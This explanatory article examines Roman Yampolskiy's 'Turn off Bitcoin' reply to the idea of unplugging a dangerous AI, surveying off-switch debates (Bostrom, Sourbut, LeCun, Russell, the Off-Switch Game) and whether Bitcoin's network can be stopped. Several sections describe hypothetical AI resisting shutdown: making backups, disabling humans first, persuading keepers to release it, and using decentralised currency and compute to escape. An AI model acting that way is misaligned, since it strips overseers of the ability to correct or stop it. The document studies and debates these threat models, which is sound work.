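# "Turn off Bitcoin": Roman Yampolskiy's reply to the idea of unplugging a dangerous AI

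## What Yampolskiy said and how the line spread

"Turn off Bitcoin" is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to the common suggestion that people could always unplug a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). He gave it in September 2025, in an interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. He dared the listener to turn off a computer virus, and then Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on computers all over the world with no company in charge. He added that a superintelligent AI would also be smarter than the people trying to stop it.

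An off switch here is any way people could stop an AI system from running, from typing a command to cutting the power. A distributed system runs on many computers at once, so losing some of them does not stop it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is better than all humans in all domains, the definition used in the interview.

Yampolskiy works at the University of Louisville in Kentucky and has long argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely. On The Diary of a CEO, the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett interviews guests at length, and AI is one of his regular subjects. Yampolskiy has not softened his position since the interview. In September 2026 he said on another podcast, The Great Simplification, that a pause in development would not be enough and that the ban on building superintelligence has to be permanent.

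### The exchange

The passage runs from about 30:20 to 31:45 in the recording. Bartlett was going through objections he had found in a paper Yampolskiy co-authored. One was that people could just switch the AI off, which Bartlett said comes up whenever the show discusses AI.

Yampolskiy began with a joke about a Nobel Prize and called the idea of unplugging a dangerous AI silly. He then asked whether anyone can turn off a virus. If you have one on your computer and don't like it, he said, turn it off. He continued, "Turn off Bitcoin network. Go ahead, I'll wait." He said nobody can turn off either one because they are distributed systems.

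Computer viruses and the Bitcoin network persist because copies of their software run on many machines, so shutting down any one machine does not stop them. The argument so far does not depend on intelligence, since a virus follows a short program and the Bitcoin network does not plan its own survival.

Yampolskiy then made a different kind of claim, about the systems he was worried about. He said they are smarter than you, will have made backups and predicted what you are going to do, and will turn you off before you can turn them off. A listener can easily mishear this part because "they" directly follows a sentence about viruses and Bitcoin, but Yampolskiy was calling superintelligent AI "smarter than you", not Bitcoin.

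Either claim can be true without the other. A very capable AI running in one building, on machines its owners could reach in five minutes, would not be a distributed system, but it might still talk its owners out of pulling the plug or act before they decided to. A crude virus on a million computers is very hard to remove, even though it can't detect the attempt. Bitcoin is evidence about whether people can stop something that is spread widely enough, but not about what a smarter opponent would do. Yampolskiy gave no example of such an opponent in the exchange. The backups involve both claims, since copying turns a program on one machine into a distributed system, and in his account the AI makes the copies itself because it anticipates an attempt to stop it.

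People often shorten the line to "Can you turn off Bitcoin?" In the recording, Yampolskiy asked the question about the virus, but he told the listener to turn off Bitcoin and then paused. The meaning is nearly the same, but the original is more clearly a dare. He did not explain why the Bitcoin network is hard to stop, and left the listener to try to imagine stopping it.

Short quotations also tend to leave out what Yampolskiy said next. He said the idea that humans will stay in control holds at levels before superintelligence, "basically what we have today". By his own account, then, the reply does not apply to the AI systems people were using in September 2025, so it does not support the claim that nobody could shut down a present-day chatbot.

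He drew the same boundary in more detail that autumn, on What Bitcoin Did's *The AI Revolution That Ends Humanity*. He separated superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Below AGI, he said, the worry is malicious people who give an AI malicious tasks. He said an AGI would resemble a clever and well-resourced human enemy, and compared the contest to ordinary computer security, where hackers sometimes get through but the fight is even. He described the contest as hopeless only against superintelligence, comparing it to squirrels against humans.

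### Earlier versions of the reply

The paper Bartlett was holding was almost certainly *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey in which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted arguments against worrying about AI by the type of mistake they saw in each. One heading is "We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI", and the passage under it addresses the claim that we can "just turn it off". The questions Bartlett asked before and after this one match two other headings, "Something Else Takes Priority" and "Giving Up on Even Trying".

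The survey's passage on the off switch does not contain the Bitcoin argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write there that the off switch may give people "a (false) sense of security" and that those who rely on it overlook numerous blind spots. As support, they point out that people spend whole careers on the problem of controlling AI and that it remains unsolved. This support is weak, because the existence of a research field shows that some people take a problem seriously but is little evidence of whether cutting the power would work.

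Two other passages in the survey come closer to what Yampolskiy said on the podcast. In the first, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who argued in 2015 that a self-copying AI could do only limited damage because "It is always possible to turn off a computer network, even if painful". The Bitcoin example is meant to show the opposite. They reply that turning it off is "likely an impossibility", and that a machine might start copying itself to preserve itself or to pursue almost any goal. In the second, they answer a critic who had written that nothing on the end of a USB cable could pull off the tricks a human uses to escape. They reply that a manipulative AI might outwit virtually any human decision, which is an early form of the smarter-opponent claim.

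Yampolskiy used the virus example even earlier, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a paper he wrote alone under the same main title. He listed "We can Always just Turn it Off" among the technical objections and called it a very common one. He answered in a single sentence that modern computer viruses are "a subset of very low capability malevolent AIs", and that once sceptics realise this they will see why switching off "may not be a practical solution". The reasoning is that if people struggle to get rid of a simple hostile program, they should not count on getting rid of a brilliant one. This assumes that a virus and a superintelligence are the same sort of thing at different strengths, which a critic could well reject.

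In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy wrote that an off switch "may not be" practical, but in the 2025 interview he called the idea silly. He also seems to have become more pessimistic about controlling AI in general. In the paper, he described whether anyone can solve the control problem as one of the most important open questions in the field, and he warned that not trying is the first step towards failure. In the interview, he said it was impossible to control a superintelligence indefinitely.

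Yampolskiy appears to have added Bitcoin to his answer to this objection, but the comparison was not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had answered the objection along similar lines in 2015, and the words "Try to unplug Bitcoin" appear in an exchange from 2020.

### How the line travelled

One early written record of the line is *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, which shanzson posted on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, soon after the episode came out. The post collects Yampolskiy's points from the interview and lists this one third. The quotation is loose. It replaces "backups" with "copies of themselves", omits the step about predicting what people will do, and stops before the qualification about present systems. The post also wrongly places Yampolskiy at the University of London, so it is not a reliable source for his exact words.

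In the post, shanzson goes beyond Yampolskiy's comparison between AI and Bitcoin and makes Bitcoin part of how an AI could escape being shut down. Stopping Bitcoin, shanzson argues, would mean shutting down the internet, and even then people might keep it running by linking their computers over Bluetooth or long-range radio. Shanzson adds that an AI could hold its own digital currency and use it to rent computing power on networks that no single company runs.

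In the comments, a reader called soycarts objected that a superintelligence able to ensure its own survival would have no need to kill people in self-defence, though shanzson had given fear of shutdown as a motive for doing so. shanzson replied that the motive applies while the AI is still on its developer's servers, where people can switch it off, and the Bitcoin argument applies once it has escaped and copied itself elsewhere. shanzson also thought that models at the time could not yet fully copy their own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and that people might be able to shut down a distributed system if its control was centralised enough. This position is much narrower than the claim in the post, and more defensible.

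Bitcoin podcasts were a natural audience, since Bitcoin holders tend to see the currency's resistance to shutdown as one of its main merits. The host of What Bitcoin Did told Yampolskiy he had sought him out after hearing him mention Bitcoin several times on The Diary of a CEO. He then apologised for asking a silly question and asked why people can't just unplug AI systems. Yampolskiy said it was a good question and replied, "Can you shut down Bitcoin network?" This wording is closer to the popular short form than anything in the September recording. He answered his own question, "Absolutely not", and gave computer viruses and the internet as a whole as further examples. He said people could in principle give up computers and electricity altogether, but millions would die.

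The host then asked whether shutting off the power would be the only option if a company announced tomorrow that a superintelligence was loose. Yampolskiy said it would probably be too late, because the AI would have enough backups and enough control to remain in charge. The host objected that it could not do so without power. Yampolskiy granted that it looks that way to us, but said that we are thinking at the level of humans, and that by then the AI might have built an army of microscopic robots. Bitcoin was no longer part of the argument by this stage. Its network also needs electricity, so the comparison does not help against a complete loss of power, and the argument depends entirely on what a smarter opponent might have prepared.

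Bitcoin podcasts remained interested in Yampolskiy after that autumn, but this is weak evidence that the line spread. BTC Sessions had him on *Mentor Sessions Ep. 072* in May 2026, and the episode's published description focuses on Bitcoin as an asset and on the idea that an AI could pay people in Bitcoin to act for it in the physical world. The unplugging exchange does not appear in that description or in the summary that What Bitcoin Did published with its own episode.

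Nobody can measure with any confidence how many people Yampolskiy's line reached. The play count for the September 2025 interview records how many times someone started a long conversation that also covered jobs, law, consent and the pace of progress. It doesn't show how many listeners got as far as the exchange at the half-hour mark, or what they remembered of it, since it lasted less than a minute and a half. The line clearly outlived the episode through clips and retellings, but these often change the words and sometimes omit Yampolskiy's name, so no search would find them all.

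The opposite idea also spreads easily. In September 2026, a year after the interview, a post on X argued that people can unplug AI because it runs on electricity. The premise is true, and the argument is as short and concrete as "Turn off Bitcoin". Within days the American radio host Kim Komando argued against the same idea for a general audience in *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan* (Komando, 2026). The idea appeals to specialists too. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper from late October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) observe that people often discuss cutting electrical power as the last resort against an AI that has escaped control.

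## The arguments for and against an off switch

### Bostrom's version from 2015

Ten years before Yampolskiy's interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered the unplugging objection with the same two arguments in a TED talk called *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* According to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, he said that shutting a computer off is "not necessarily so easy to do if we've grown dependent on the system", and asked where the off switch to the internet is. He then asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked the off switch to humanity, although they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary that can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than we are.

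Bostrom's internet example is mainly about dependence. Even if engineers could disconnect most of the internet, few governments would order it, because so much else would stop working. Yampolskiy chose Bitcoin, which far fewer people rely on, because its software runs on so many machines.

The chimpanzee comparison supports the claim about smarter opponents with a real case of one species failing to control a cleverer one. But defenders of the off switch rely on the fact that people build AI systems and supply their electricity, whereas chimpanzees did not build humans and never controlled their food supply.

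Bostrom's conclusion was more cautious than Yampolskiy's. He said that "we should not be confident that we have this under control". IBTimes UK turned this into a headline saying that machine superintelligence "will have no off switch". He also doubted that sealing an AI off from the network would work, since human hackers already get past such barriers by tricking employees. He thought the answer was to build an AI that shares human values, so that it is still safe when it escapes.

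One LessWrong reader, commenting under *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online*, agreed with all this but argued that Bostrom should change his standard reply. Even if one team could contain its AI perfectly, the reader wrote, terrorists or careless developers could still build another and release it. A second reader answered that this was just another reason to worry, not the true reason in place of the risk of an AI escaping, since trying to contain an AI would be extremely unsafe even in a world with only one team. The first reader explained that the point was meant to add to Bostrom's reply, and the second accepted this. The addition is a good one, and it applies equally to off switches, because a developer with a perfectly reliable switch can stop only its own AI.

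### Six ways a system can be hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut gave the fullest list of obstacles in *Can't we just unplug it?*, which he wrote after British foreign office officials asked him that question. He described six properties that make any system harder to shut down, and treated whether an AI would want to resist as a separate question. He thought a high enough degree of any one property could prevent a shutdown.

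| Property | Why it makes unplugging harder | Example | In Yampolskiy's September 2025 reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system becomes powerful before people can react | An AI that improves AI systems, which then improve it further | No |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its power or its harmful aims until too late | An AI that hides its aims from its developers | No |
| Redundancy | No single failure stops it | Online services that keep running when someone cuts the power to some machines | Yes, in the Bitcoin example |
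| Dependence | Removing it would damage things people value | Oxygen in the air, which killed most early life but which most life now needs | No |
| Defence | It can fight back, or deter people from trying | Weapons, hacking or propaganda | Yes, in the claim that the AI will turn people off first |
| Replication | It spreads to new places faster than people can clear it | Computer viruses and invasive species | Yes, in the virus example and the backups |

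Yampolskiy's reply therefore uses redundancy, defence and replication. It leaves out dependence, which Sourbut expected to cause the earliest trouble. Sourbut meant both economic reliance on AI and emotional attachment to it, since people who think of an AI as a friend or partner may object to switching it off. Yampolskiy raised dependence later that autumn, when he told the podcast What Bitcoin Did that giving up computers and electricity would kill millions.

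Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, based his answer mainly on dependence in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He said he used to explain why a machine would resist shutdown, but now argued more simply that people will not shut it down. Companies' share prices depend on deploying AI widely, he said, and hobbyists were already running open-source systems on their own hardware. The host, Spencer Greenberg, added that if 90% of companies fitted an off switch and 10% did not, the danger would remain. These arguments do not require a superintelligence, so they are easier to believe than the second half of Yampolskiy's reply. They are also less conclusive, because governments and companies can change their minds about a system they can still stop.

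### The case that people control the machines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the off switch. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told reporters in Paris that AI would not take over the world. As Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, he said, "It's still going to run on a data center somewhere with an off switch". He added that if you realise it's not safe, you just don't build it. Even so, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. The software engineer Grady Booch takes a similar view. Philosophy Talk's *Should You Fear AI?* summarises a TED talk in which he argued that people would teach machines human morals and could always unplug them.

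Their case begins with an AI's dependence on people, who make its chips, supply its power and replace the parts that fail. In a 2017 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out how slowly the physical world changes. He described factories that still ran software from 1990 and needed teams of tradespeople to rewire equipment, and he expected people to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". An AI that destroyed or drove off those people would lose the workforce that keeps it running.

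LeCun made a related point in a 2019 Facebook argument, which a LessWrong user preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack because of its size and needs, and that the attacker need not be clever: "A virus is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you." LeCun meant a biological virus, and his point was that something simple can defeat something intelligent, which would also apply to people attacking a superintelligence. Yampolskiy drew the opposite lesson from computer viruses, which he used to show that people struggle to stop even a simple program. LeCun is right that intelligence does not make a machine invulnerable, but he assumes that attackers can find and reach the machines.

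The usual reply is that the people who look after the machines are a weak point. This changed the mind of Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist and broadcaster. Closing the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, he recalled saying in public that he was not afraid of AI because he could just unplug it or shoot it. He then heard a podcast guest respond that an AI in a sealed box "gets out of the box every time". Tyson concluded that a machine that understood his wants and feelings could find an argument to convince him to let it out. He compared this to luring a wary chimpanzee into a room with a banana, a trick the chimpanzee would not have foreseen.

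Tyson's story explains why the reply is persuasive, but the guest's "every time" was an assertion about a machine nobody had built. Tyson is a former defender of the off switch, though his views did not move steadily in one direction. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that he dismissed the idea of AI overlords in a later conference talk. More recently, TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reported that he wants an international treaty banning superintelligence.

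### Where a powerful AI would run

LeCun pictures a dangerous AI in a data centre, while Yampolskiy pictures it spread across a network like Bitcoin's. Readers on LessWrong argued about this in 2020. One had imagined a superintelligence in a box that people could unplug whenever they wanted, so the danger was that it would talk them out of it. That reader changed their mind after reading the line "Try to unplug Bitcoin", and now thought it obvious that the most powerful programs would be spread over many computers from the start.

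Another reader disagreed, arguing that it is easier to write a program for one computer than to build a distributed system that tolerates failures, and that a program like AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, runs on a particular computer with an off switch. The reader accepted that a smart AI with internet access might soon copy itself widely, but wrote that "it would start in a box." Someone replied that AlphaGo was a poor example, because the version that first beat a professional player had run on several computers. Brooks likewise describes the AlphaGo that played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as a distributed application running on many machines.

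The correction about AlphaGo is accurate, but it does not make AlphaGo much like Bitcoin. One company controlled all of AlphaGo's machines and could have stopped them all, whereas Bitcoin's machines belong to a great many people and no one controls them all. Running a program on many computers protects it against breakdowns, but it prevents the owner from shutting the program down only if some of the computers are outside the owner's control. So the second reader was right about the starting point, and the first reader's worry applies only if the AI escapes or somebody releases it.

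### Whether there would be a warning

Defenders also expect people to have plenty of time to react. Brooks argued that superintelligent machines would not suddenly arrive in an otherwise unchanged world. He wrote that merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then more intelligent and belligerent ones, and only then any that wanted to be rid of us. People would adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this passage with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), and said he expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He still thought catastrophic risk from AI and robots was worth worrying about, because they act directly on the physical world and because one flaw can expose a whole class of systems at once.

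LeCun made the same argument using aeroplanes in Time's interview *Yann LeCun*. He rejected the idea that someone will switch on a superintelligence, get it slightly wrong and immediately lose control. He compared that to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people aboard without testing it. TechSpot reported a version in which progress passes through an AI about as capable as a rat, which would not take over the world and would still run in a data centre with an off switch.

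The aeroplane comparison works if failures in testing resemble the failures that matter later. But an AI that could recognise a test might behave differently during it, which a badly designed wing can't do. This is what Sourbut meant by imperceptibility, and he noted that researchers could not yet read an AI's aims from its internal workings. His point about speed is a separate difficulty, because the grumpy stage might be short if AI systems begin to improve AI systems. Warnings also help only if people act on them. Brooks and LeCun have shown that warnings are likely, but not that anyone would respond by switching off a profitable system, and Leahy's argument about share prices is a reason to doubt that they would.

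### Whether an AI would resist being switched off

Only the second half of Yampolskiy's reply, that a superintelligence would make backups and act against people, depends on the AI having a reason to stay on.

Yann LeCun thinks an AI would have no survival instinct unless people gave it one. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate each other. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he told a conference in India in February 2026 that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them".

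The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that no instinct is needed. In the 2019 argument he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is any chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human, then the plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button. The robot would do this without hating anyone or fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since most are easier to reach while the machine is running. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that machines with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying on.

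LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive and you can turn it off. That is true of coffee, but not of a goal with no end point, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another participant had already mentioned. His main answer was that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, or without a way to add new ones when problems appeared. He compared it to building a car without brakes. He added that if all else failed, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would beat it, given similar computing power.

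Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's objection is a good answer to stories about killer robots, but in making it he concedes that an all-powerful robot could stop people from switching it off.

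LeCun and Russell argued about safeguards using the example of Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and that this showed people can change a bad objective. Russell answered that the change was needed because the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. He added that the system belonged to a corporation pursuing profit, so "we cannot switch it off". Both had a point. Facebook's engineers did correct their software, but the software could not stop them. Adding a safeguard to a machine that resists changes would be as hard as switching it off.

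Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that the real disagreement might be about how much risk was acceptable. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could fix a machine's goals, while Russell was not. By then the people in the thread were arguing about whether anyone would build a machine like the one Russell described, and nobody was disputing his mathematics. Researchers have since begun testing current models for resistance to shutdown.

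### The off-switch game

Russell had already helped to work out what a machine without this motive would look like. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

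Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone and waiting for the human, which is worth 4 more than acting at once. The human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the switch protects the robot from its own mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

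If the human judges correctly only with probability *p* whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4. At 90% accuracy that comes to 5, and waiting is still best. At 60% it falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and below 60% the robot does better by ignoring the human. The robot's own best guess, that the action is good, is right 60% of the time, so in this example it should defer only to someone who judges the action better than it does.

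Certainty weakens the result in the same way. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good, the human has to be right more than 99% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. If the robot is completely sure, waiting for a perfect human is no better than acting at once, and any chance of human error makes disabling the switch the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

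This is a problem for the off switch, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people in every domain. If that includes judging what is good for people, they would be in the toddler's position. The best answer is that people know things about their own wishes that a machine may not, however clever it is. A machine that recognised this would still have something to learn from a person trying to switch it off.

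Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the mathematics to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the original's assumptions about both were rarely realistic.

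The game's largest assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. Russell's coffee robot does not, so it would have no reason to wait for a human's decision, however good the human's judgement. The result therefore supports LeCun only in showing that a machine can be both intelligent and willing to be switched off. But somebody has to know how to build such a machine, and Russell complained that the field's standard methods gave machines fixed goals instead.

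### Where the two sides part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Yampolskiy assumes that nobody can turn off Bitcoin or a computer virus. If people can stop such systems, or damage them enough to make them harmless, his comparison is much weaker.

The two sides also disagree about whether an AI could run outside its developer's machines. LeCun's answer works if the AI is confined to data centres whose owners want it stopped, but not if the AI can copy itself, or people have already copied it, to computers those owners do not control. Whether it could run elsewhere depends on factors such as the size of the model's files and the hardware needed to run them.

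Finally, they disagree about whether people would use a working switch in time. Brooks and Schneier expect to see trouble coming. Leahy expects companies to keep their systems running anyway, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to act first.

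## Whether Bitcoin and computer viruses can be turned off

Bitcoin's network has run continuously since 2009, and no government or company has stopped it. Some have damaged it, though, so the answer to Yampolskiy's dare depends on what counts as turning it off. An opponent could try to disconnect the computers, stop or take over the mining, outlaw the currency, or make people lose confidence in it.

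### How Bitcoin runs without an operator

Bitcoin is a shared record of payments. Thousands of computers called nodes store the record, check each new payment against the rules, and pass valid ones to other nodes. Operators called miners collect the payments into batches called blocks. To add a block to the record, a miner's machines must solve a puzzle by making an enormous number of guesses, and the first miner to solve it earns new bitcoins and fees. Anyone with the hardware and electricity can become a miner (Raghavan and Schneier, 2021, *Bitcoin’s Greatest Feature Is Also Its Existential Threat*).

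Bitcoin's software changes the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, so that a block takes about ten minutes on average however many miners there are. If half the mining power disappeared overnight, blocks would take about 20 minutes, and the next adjustment would be at most four weeks away instead of two. If nine-tenths disappeared, blocks would take 100 minutes and the wait could last 20 weeks. Payments would be slow until the adjustment, but they would still go through. Once the puzzle became easier, each remaining miner would earn more bitcoins than before, which would give others a reason to come back.

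### Disconnecting the nodes

Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *Bitcoin Under Stress*, measured how well Bitcoin's network would survive damage to the internet's undersea cables. They used data on Bitcoin's nodes from 2014 to 2025 and simulated the loss of more and more cables. Their model joins 225 countries by undersea links and land borders. In each run, they removed some undersea links, kept all the land links, and counted as disconnected every node in a country that lost contact with the main group of connected countries.

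They set the failure threshold at more than 10% of nodes disconnected. At that level new blocks spread measurably more slowly, and miners in isolated countries risk producing blocks that the rest of the network will discard. The threshold varies greatly with the kind of damage:

| What fails | Share that has to fail to disconnect more than 10% of nodes |
|---|---|
| Undersea links at random | 72–92%, depending on the year |
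| Undersea links, starting with the best-connected | 45% |
| Undersea links, starting with those most critical to routes between countries | 20% |
| Routing capacity, starting with the networks that host the most nodes | 5% |

These figures cover only nodes whose location is visible on the ordinary internet. The 5% figure matters most for a government, because reaching it would not require cutting cables. The five largest hosts were Hetzner, OVH, Comcast, Amazon and Google Cloud, and regulators in a few countries could order them to disconnect the Bitcoin nodes they host.

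Even so, crossing the threshold would disrupt Bitcoin without shutting it down, since nearly 90% of the nodes would still be connected. In the simulation, randomly removing 98% of the undersea links disconnected only about 46% of nodes. Operators of disconnected nodes would keep their copies of the record and could rejoin through another company or after engineers repaired the cables.

Wu and Neumueller compared the model with 68 verified cable faults, 87% of which changed the number of nodes by less than 5%. The largest, off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024, damaged seven or eight cables, or 1–2% of the world's total, which is far below any of the thresholds for cables. It affected 13 African countries, but the region had only five to seven Bitcoin nodes. The faults therefore confirm that small accidents do little harm, but the thresholds come from the simulation.

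Many operators also run their nodes through Tor, a network that hides a computer's location by passing its traffic through a series of volunteers' servers. In 2025, 13,254 of the 20,766 nodes that researchers could reach used Tor, so about 64% of the reachable nodes would remain even if all those outside Tor were lost. The reachable nodes are only about 40% of the estimated total, because many others are behind firewalls and home routers.

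Servers in Germany, France and the Netherlands provide most of Tor's capacity. Wu and Neumueller treat this as a strength, because those countries have so many cables and land links that accidents are unlikely to isolate them. But it is a weakness if the opponent is a government, because those three governments acting together could remove more than half of Tor's capacity. Wu and Neumueller's model assumes that Tor nodes lose contact when less than half survives. Node operators could still return to the ordinary internet, but this would reveal where they are.

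### Stopping the miners

The largest real test of whether Bitcoin can be turned off came in 2021, when China cracked down on mining. East Asia had held 74% of the world's mining power in 2019 and 65% in 2020, most of it in China. According to *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), a blog post about possible attacks on the currency, total mining power fell 51% between 10 May and 1 July 2021.

Total mining power passed its earlier peak within about a year, as miners moved their machines abroad and others expanded. North America's share rose from 30% in 2021 to 44% in 2022. By December 2025, total mining power had reached about 1,120 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, up from about 240 three years earlier. Mining never ended in China, and Wu and Neumueller put the country's share at 14% of the world total in 2025.

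China's mining ban is the best evidence for Yampolskiy's example. A powerful state that hosted most of the industry tried to stop mining, and the network kept running. But China acted alone, and miners could move to countries that tolerated or welcomed them. The ban is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the United States, China, Russia and Europe all wanted Bitcoin gone.

Miners also switch off their machines without any ban when they lose money. *Bitcoin Is Crashing So Hard That Miners Are Unplugging Their Equipment* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that large companies began unplugging machines in February 2026, when an average miner spent about $87,000 to produce a bitcoin that sold for about $63,000. By the end of July the puzzle's difficulty was 19.9% below its November 2025 peak, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). The network adjusted to the loss, as it had in 2021.

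### Taking over the mining

A miner with more than half of all mining power could add blocks faster than everyone else combined. That miner could undo recent payments, or could add only empty blocks and ignore other miners' blocks that contained payments. The network would still be running, but nobody could use it. A majority attack sustained indefinitely is therefore the closest thing Bitcoin has to an off switch.

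*Sabotaging Bitcoin* discusses a 2024 paper by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady, who estimated that the machines needed for a majority of Bitcoin's mining power would cost about $6.77 billion, excluding electricity. They argued that an attacker could recover the money by betting on a fall in Bitcoin's price and then causing one.

The blog post accepts their technical analysis but finds the attack impractical. It considers a smaller version in which an outsider gets 30% of total mining power and waits for a lucky run of blocks. Buying and running the machines would cost up to $7.66 billion, and data centres would cost about $27 billion more. The attacker would need to buy two years of the leading manufacturer's spare production, and other miners would notice.

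To gain a majority at the end of 2025, an attacker would have had to match all existing mining power. At the same price of $14.11 for each trillion guesses per second, the machines would have cost roughly $15.8 billion. They would also have needed another 22 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the whole network was using, and more than four and a half years of spare production. A crash in Bitcoin's price makes the attack cheaper, because miners who are losing money switch off and sell their machines. Miners were under record revenue pressure in early December 2026, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026).

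The post concludes that neither outsiders nor existing miners could make the attack work, but it assumes that they want to double their money. A government that wanted to destroy Bitcoin could accept a loss, and could seize machines instead of buying them. China might have managed this before 2021, while most of the machines were within its reach. It would be harder now, since all of North America had only 36% of mining power in 2025. Node operators could also fight back by agreeing to switch to a different puzzle, which would make the attacker's specialised machines useless, along with those of every honest miner.

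### Outlawing Bitcoin or destroying confidence in it

Governments could also greatly reduce Bitcoin's value without shutting it down. Raghavan and Schneier imagined someone adding banned political texts to Bitcoin's record, where nobody can delete them. China might respond by ordering its miners to reject the blocks containing those texts, which would split Bitcoin into a Chinese version and a foreign one. Other governments might do the same. If a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, ten equal fragments would together be worth a tenth of the original, since 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10. Each fragment would also be easier to attack.

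The squared relationship is only a rule of thumb, so the figure of a tenth is illustrative. Two months after the article appeared, China began driving miners out, and no lasting Chinese version of Bitcoin followed. Still, the scenario shows how governments could ruin Bitcoin as a currency without finding all its nodes.

A flaw in Bitcoin's mathematics might do the same. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The National Security Agency, one of the three, also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency's guidance does not say that anyone has broken those methods.

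Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm, but said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Bitcoin does not use those standards. It relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that a payment comes from the coins' owner, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out.

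The statements therefore don't show whether Bitcoin is broken or safe, but investors still reacted badly. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that the price fell more than 10% on 3 December, to under $51,000. By 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level a month earlier.

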